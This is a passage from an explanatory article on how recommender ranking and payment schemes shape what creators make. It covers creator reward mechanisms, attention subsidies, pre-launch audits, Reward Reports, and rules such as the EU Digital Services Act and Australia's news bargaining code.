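| Both baking | 35 and 35 | 0 and 0 | 70 |
| One baking, one comedy | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 100 |

If creators are paid per view, neither baker wants to switch to comedy, because her pay would fall from 35 to 30, so the comedy fans have nothing to watch. If creators are paid for what each adds, a second baking video earns nothing, so one baker moves to comedy and everyone has something to watch. But this payment rule breaks the second principle, because the total paid for baking falls from 70 to 0 when the second baking video appears.

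Yao and colleagues show that in some simple markets, every equilibrium under the usual schemes loses at least 1/K of the possible benefit, where K is the number of items the platform shows each user (so at least a fifth with five items). They propose a family of schemes, called backward rewarding mechanisms, that keep the first principle and drop the second. A platform that has defined total benefit can choose a scheme under which any change that raises a creator's income raises total benefit by the same amount. If creators have a limited number of options and keep making changes that raise their income, they eventually reach an equilibrium. The rule by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz that sometimes leaves a space empty belongs to this family.

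The best arrangement is always an equilibrium under such a scheme, but creators may still settle on a worse one. Suppose there are 70 baking fans and 30 comedy fans. Creator A's videos are worth 1 to each baking fan or 0.9 to each comedy fan, while B's are worth 0.9 or 0.2. If A makes baking videos and B makes comedy, the total value is 76. Swapping would raise it to 90, but neither will switch alone, because A's reward would fall from 70 to 21 and B's from 6 to 0.

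A real platform would face other difficulties. If someone copies the cook's video perfectly, both videos become replaceable and her pay drops to nothing. A rival could do this out of spite, or threaten to unless she paid him, and generated video makes copying easy. The platform would need to identify who made each video first. Yao and colleagues also assume that the platform knows exactly how much each video is worth to each user. If it uses predicted watch time instead, the scheme will pay creators for adding watch time, even if they do it with shocking openings. The researchers' schemes did better than the usual ones in simulations, but simulations cannot show how creators would react to a pay cut caused by someone else's video.

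### Using attention to pay for effort

Many creators receive no money from the platform, so exposure is the main reward it can offer them. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* models how a platform funded by advertising would use this reward. In the model, a video's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by her effort, and she makes more effort for a larger audience. Viewers give up other uses of their time to watch videos and advertisements.

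The best ranking for the platform sometimes shows people videos they don't want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer loses 1 by watching any video and gains the video's quality if it suits their interests. A creator puts in 1 unit of effort per 100 views, and each unit adds 2 to her video's quality. If 100 baking fans see her video, its quality is 2 and each fan has a net gain of 1, for a total of 100. If the platform also shows it to 50 comedy fans who get nothing from it, her effort rises to 1.5 and the quality to 3. The baking fans now gain 2 each, the comedy fans lose 1 each, and the total is 150. The paper calls these unwanted recommendations "attention subsidies".

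The same reasoning produces an "attention cliff", a threshold below which creators get no audience, even if they miss it only slightly. Suppose a less able creator produces 1.1 units of quality per unit of effort. With an audience of all 100 baking fans, she makes a video of quality 1.1, which is just worth watching, but with only ten she makes one of quality 0.11, which wastes their time. The platform should therefore give her a large audience or none.

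According to the paper, this serves the platform's interest. If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued each video, it would choose the ranking that benefited viewers most, then show them enough advertisements to cancel out that benefit. In the example, subsidising the baker makes room for 150 advertisements instead of 100, and viewers end up no better off.

Real platforms know less, so viewers keep some of the benefit. But the platform then values a creator only for the part of the benefit it can turn into advertising income, whereas a ranking designed for viewers would include all of it. This can distort what creators make and what people watch. Knowing less also makes the platform more selective about creators, and niche subjects may disappear because their audiences are too small.

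Platforms can reward creators partly with money instead of showing their videos to uninterested people. In an extension of the model, creators below a certain ability receive only attention, while those above it receive a fixed amount of attention plus payments. As advertising becomes more profitable, each viewer's time becomes more valuable to the platform, so it pays its best creators more and shows their videos to fewer uninterested people.

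The model assumes that effort always improves a video, so it leaves out clickbait. If the cook could use her extra effort to make her openings more shocking, a subsidy might reward that instead of better videos. To avoid this, the platform would need to tie exposure to a measure of quality, which is hard to find.

### Predicting creators' responses before launch

Hron and colleagues propose a pre-launch audit in which engineers freeze the trained model and its description of users, then let simulated creators adjust their content until no small change brings them more exposure. The engineers can repeat the audit with different settings and use the results to change the design or warn moderators what to look for.

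The audit assumes that creators are rational, know everything relevant and can give their videos any combination of the model's features. Hron and colleagues compare these assumptions with YouTube, where income rises with views, and popular creators have detailed audience statistics and can copy what works for others. A small number of creators account for most of the traffic, so an audit could concentrate on them. The researchers think creators' full control over the features is probably the least realistic assumption.

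The audit also keeps users' tastes and the model fixed. After a real launch, engineers would retrain the model on the creators' new videos, and a response that the audit had predicted might no longer benefit the creators. The audit leaves out visitors who arrive from links on other sites.

The model is also limited to the kinds of content in its training data. If nobody has yet opened a cooking video with a shocking claim, the model may have no feature that represents this tactic, in which case the simulated creators cannot discover it. The game also leaves out clickbait, so an audit meant to detect it would have to add it as an option for creators, with a realistic estimate of its downside.

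A platform could check how reliable such an audit is by testing it on a past ranking change. Facebook, for example, could take its model from just before the change, predict what newspapers would post, and compare the prediction with their actual posts. If the audit did no better than assuming that nothing would change, the platform would have little reason to rely on it for the next launch. The platform would also need to run the audit from several starting points, because the game can have more than one equilibrium.

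### What a Reward Report would record

These checks are more useful if someone has written down what the designers expected. Recording those expectations is one purpose of the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose. Each report has six sections, and several of its questions concern exogenous feedback. The table shows how the video app's engineers might answer those questions.

| Part of the report | What it asks for | Possible answer for the video app |
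|---|---|---|
| Environment details | What the system takes into account and what it leaves out | Viewers' histories are included. Creators' choices are not. |
| Oversight metrics | Measures to watch without optimising for them | Share of new videos with misleading openings |
| Update triggers | Events that require a new review | That share rises by a quarter within three months |
| Changelog | What changed, when and why | Weight on watch time reduced in May after the share rose |

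In the environment section, designers also report any gap they have observed between what they expected and what happened. If the app's engineers expected creators to carry on as before, they would have to record that shocking openings had spread. The changelog would give researchers the dates of ranking changes, which they need to compare content before and after.

Gilbert and colleagues, who proposed the idea, also wrote the published examples. One covers Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and was written after consulting its designers. Others cover the film recommender MovieLens, the game-playing program MuZero and a traffic-control project. They also keep a public collection that others can add to. These examples show that the questions can be answered for a variety of systems, but not whether a company with a large commercial feed would answer them candidly or change its ranking because of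 the answers.

A company could also choose triggers that it never expects to reach. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a trigger might be a request from a group with the power to demand an audit, but a company is unlikely to grant that power voluntarily. In their white paper, they therefore recommend making the reports part of outside oversight where safety is critical.

### The Digital Services Act

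The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to do some of this. Its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommenders influence the risks, which include negative effects on elections, civic debate, and media freedom and pluralism. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by adapting their recommenders.

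Exogenous feedback fits within this list, though the list does not name it. If a ranking leads parties to write more attacks, that is arguably a negative effect on civic debate. But a platform could assess civic debate by counting how often users see abusive posts, without checking whether its ranking had caused anyone to write them. The Act does require platforms to consider deliberate manipulation of their services, including through fake accounts and automation, but that is different from ordinary editorial work such as rewriting a headline under a newspaper's own name.

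A proper assessment would have to follow the same parties or publishers through a ranking change to check for both adaptation and selection.

In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, penalising X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not test how the Act applies to ranking, because these violations concern deception and access, and a platform could correct all three without changing what its ranking rewards.

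The Act's transparency rules give creators some help. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. The cook could learn that watch time counts for a lot, but she would still have to work out that a shocking opening increases it. Article 17 requires platforms to give their reasons when they demote a post for breaking the law or their own rules, but not when a post simply gets a low score.

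Article 38 gives users of the largest platforms the right to a version of the recommender that is not based on profiling them. That version may help the users who choose it, but creators have little reason to change their work unless most of their audience chooses it too.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may do more for research on exogenous feedback than the other provisions. It lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They could ask for several years of posts by Polish parties, how many views each post got from the ranking, and when the ranking changed. They could then count how many posts were attacks instead of relying on one party's estimate. Platforms can ask for changes to a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, and they are likely to do so if researchers ask for the exact weights in a ranking.

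### Rules written for suppliers

Other laws on recommenders also mostly protect users. Chinese rules from 2022 forbid algorithms that encourage addiction and require companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to consider how their algorithms affect people's exposure to illegal content and children's exposure to harmful content.

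A few rules are designed to help suppliers. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses required platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking, so that hotels and online shops could understand their position in search results. It protected businesses that sell to consumers through a platform, so it would cover a cook who sells knives there more clearly than one who only posts videos.

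Australia's 2021 news bargaining code goes further for news businesses, requiring government-designated platforms to give them at least 14 days' notice of any algorithm change likely to significantly affect their traffic. The aim is to protect publishers from sudden losses, but the notice could also help researchers detect exogenous feedback, because they would know when publishers learned of the change and when it took effect.

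Advance notice would probably also speed up the response. A newsroom that heard about a new weight on comments two weeks before it took effect could have its most divisive headlines ready on the first day. Researchers would then have to start their comparison before the notice, since posts from those two weeks might already reflect it.
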